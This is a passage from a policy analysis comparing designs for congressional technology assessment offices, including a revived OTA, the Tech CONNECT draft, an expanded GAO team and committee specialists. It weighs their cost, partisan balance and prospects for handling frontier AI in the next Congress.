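This design corrects a fault in OTA, which excluded ordinary members. Takano's 2019 version would already have let any member request an assessment and would have discouraged duplication, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. In a 2023 summary of a Senate bill with the same title, Sen. Luján's office proposed another remedy for slow reports, requiring OTA to give Congress preliminary findings during a study. That would suit frontier AI well, because members could use early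 results before a model went out of date.

The 14-day promise may put the new office in competition with CRS and GAO, which already answer many questions faster, in the area where Congress has the most help. The questions could also take up all of the staff's time. At $6 million a year, the office could afford about 21 people. If 15 of them were analysts and each of the 541 members' offices asked two questions a year, each analyst would have about 72 questions, or roughly one every three working days, and no time for anything else. The assessments would have no comparable deadline, so managers would be tempted to postpone them.

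The office could limit duplication by sending routine questions to CRS on the day they arrive. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the office would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Coordination would be harder for full assessments, since GAO would still be producing them. If the office and GAO both wanted to study AI agents, someone would have to decide which of them should do it.

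MeriTalk describes an unusual rule that would require the board to balance the number of assessments it undertakes for members of each party "to the greatest extent practicable". The director would report the totals every year, and the board would publish them. If Democrats made 30 requests, Republicans made 10 and the office had room for eight, strict balance would mean four for each party. The office would then accept 40 per cent of Republican requests and about 13 per cent of Democratic ones.

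That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an office that both parties have to support. But equal numbers don't guarantee equal effort, since one party might get four short papers while the other gets four major studies. The rule should also encourage joint requests, which are harder to slant, perhaps by counting each one toward both parties' totals.

The board's power is a further risk. If the board only chose topics, Congress would lose a study or two over a disagreement. If its members also had to endorse the findings, they could deadlock as the French committee did.

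The bill would allow scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research bodies to join the office for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. They would bring fresh knowledge, but most would leave before finishing a full assessment. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop mentions lifting the 1972 Act's ban on laboratories, so the office would probably have to pay others to do any testing.

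The most obvious weakness of H.R. 10946 is its lack of funding. If it passed without an appropriation, it would improve the rules for an office that has no staff.

### The Tech CONNECT draft

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, published a different plan in July 2026. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which has nearly the same name as the office the 2019 panel recommended. The commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the proposal.

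The draft's rules for choosing leaders are meant to prevent duplication. A House and a Senate committee would recommend six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint one of them as adviser for a renewable five-year term. If the adviser came from CRS, the deputy would have to come from STAA, and vice versa. Between them, the two leaders should know what each agency can do and whom to call.

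The office could answer questions from any member or committee, hold monthly briefings, help committees recruit advisers, and keep a database of science fellows and vacancies. It could also lend staff to committees. For example, a committee might borrow a specialist for the months it was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The specialist would then return to the office, which would keep the notes. GAO already lends staff to committees, so the benefit would depend on whether the new office could find better AI specialists.

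In its fact sheet, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology describes a hub that would direct questions to CRS, STAA or another source, and do extra research only on questions outside their remit. That limit would be sensible, but the bill doesn't include it. The office would provide "education or an assessment" on any scientific matter that a member or committee asked about. It could exchange information with GAO, CRS and the Congressional Budget Office, but would not have to. The bill also drops the coordinating council from 2019 and the duty to do horizon scanning. It would therefore allow an ambitious adviser to build a small rival to GAO.

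The minority party would have less protection than it had under OTA. When one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January, its members hold both posts that appoint the adviser and lead both committees that recommend candidates. Either chamber could also remove the adviser by its own resolution, so an adviser who found a flaw in the House majority's AI bill would have reason to fear dismissal. The rule that candidates come from two nonpartisan agencies offers some protection, but requiring both parties' leaders to agree on the appointment would offer more.

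The monthly briefings would include "contributions from leaders in technology industries", but the draft does not require any from their critics or from independent researchers. The draft gives the office no power over companies, though federal agencies would have to disclose information it requested unless a law prohibited them. That information could include the federal testing centre's results, which GAO can already request.

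The bill also gives congressional leaders 90 days to make the first appointment, but mistakenly cites the paragraph on removing the adviser. This is easy to fix, and a committee considering the bill would surely correct it.

### Committee staff and mixed designs

Congress could instead pay for more specialists on its committees. Each committee's chair and senior minority member would choose the specialists' work, so it would fit the bills the committee is considering. Eight House committees might have handled the Great American AI Act. If each hired one specialist for the majority and one for the minority, they would hire 16 people in total. At GAO's average cost per person, $6 million could pay for more than that.

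Those 16 people would often look up the same facts, and most of what they knew about frontier models would come from the same few companies, so they would not be 16 independent sources. Committees can easily reduce repetition if their specialists share factual notes and keep only political advice private.

In *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020), Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman consider expanding STAA and reviving OTA, and prefer doing both, with different capacities and specialisations for each office. They would also give OTA's director more power and put more emphasis on economics, according to Duffany. For frontier AI, GAO could check how well federal agencies test models while a new office studied the models and the companies' safeguards. That split would suit GAO's legal powers, but the law or a written agreement would have to specify it, because both offices would want the more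 interesting studies.

| Design | Who sets the agenda | What it adds | How it coordinates | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger STAA | GAO, following laws and committee leaders' requests | More people, available soonest | Shared managers, and existing arrangements with CRS | A fight over audits costs it money or trust |
| Congressional Office of Technology | A board of members for assessments, any member for quick help | A staff devoted to technology, with horizon scanning | A duty to work with GAO and CRS | It gets no money, or quick questions take up all its time |
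| Tech CONNECT | The adviser, in response to members and committees | Referrals, recruitment and staff on loan | Leaders from CRS and STAA, with voluntary exchange of information | It drifts into GAO's work, or one chamber dismisses the adviser |
| Committee specialists | Chairs and senior minority members | Advice close to the drafting | Personal contact | Work is repeated, and people leave after elections |

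None of these designs fully prevents duplicate work on private requests, because CRS can't show another agency its confidential memos. It could share a list of subjects, updated weekly, without naming the member or repeating the question. GAO could then see, for example, that CRS had just looked into watermarks, and ask the analyst for any public material. POST already makes a similar check in Britain.

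### Prospects in the next Congress

The sponsors of H.R. 10946 introduced it about two months before the end of the current Congress. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Congress also has a spending deadline, a defence bill and nominations to deal with in December, so it is very unlikely to pass this bill, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

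They will have a friendlier Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, though she expects politics to make it harder than quantum computing or fusion. Hakeem Jeffries said in September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

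Takano's bill did not advance in 2021 and 2022, even though Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers. Duffany counts 51 cosponsors for the 2019 version, 31 for the next and 11 for the one after that. Only one of the 51 was a Republican. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and the president would have to sign the bill. Thom Tillis, the Republican who led earlier Senate versions, is retiring, and his staff said in 2025 that he did not plan to sponsor another.

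Obernolte's support is valuable because he can tell his Republican colleagues that the office would help them too. Republicans are about to lose control of the committees and many committee staff, which gives them a new reason to want an office that answers requests from every member. Democrats may feel less urgency because they are about to gain committee staff.

Congress may find it easier to fund OTA than to pass the bill. The 1972 Act is still in force, so appropriators could put $6 million for OTA into a spending law and leave the new rules for later. But the Act's limit on who can request a study would then apply. Appropriators will also have to decide how much to give GAO. If they took the $6 million from GAO's STAA team, Congress would pay to set up a new office and might get less analysis for a year or two.

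Democrats will first use their majority to investigate. Hendrix and Jackson have collected lawmakers' plans to examine AI companies, data centres, surveillance and Nvidia's chip sales. On 23 November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. In January, committees will want people who can read technical records, but the 2019 panel thought a new agency would take one to two years to set up. So committees are more likely to borrow or hire a few specialists quickly, and some chairs may then see less need for a central office.

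Members also disagree about whether AI should have its own committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying to protect their jurisdictions from a select committee. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee. He lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

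A joint committee could end up functioning as a central office. Some people interviewed by the National Academy of Public Administration wanted help like that of the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff draft proposals, estimate how much revenue they would raise, and advise at every stage of a tax bill. An AI committee with similar staff could comment on definitions for both chambers and save eight committees from each doing the same research. The committee would be much harder to abolish than OTA was if Congress also required its analysis before a vote.

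Existing committee chairs have a selfish reason to oppose a new AI panel, but they can also reasonably object that AI now comes up in bills on defence, health, finance and employment, and one panel could not master all those subjects. It might also repeat hearings that their committees already hold. A joint committee that could only study and advise would threaten the chairs less, but it would need their permission to change any part of the FRONTIER Act.
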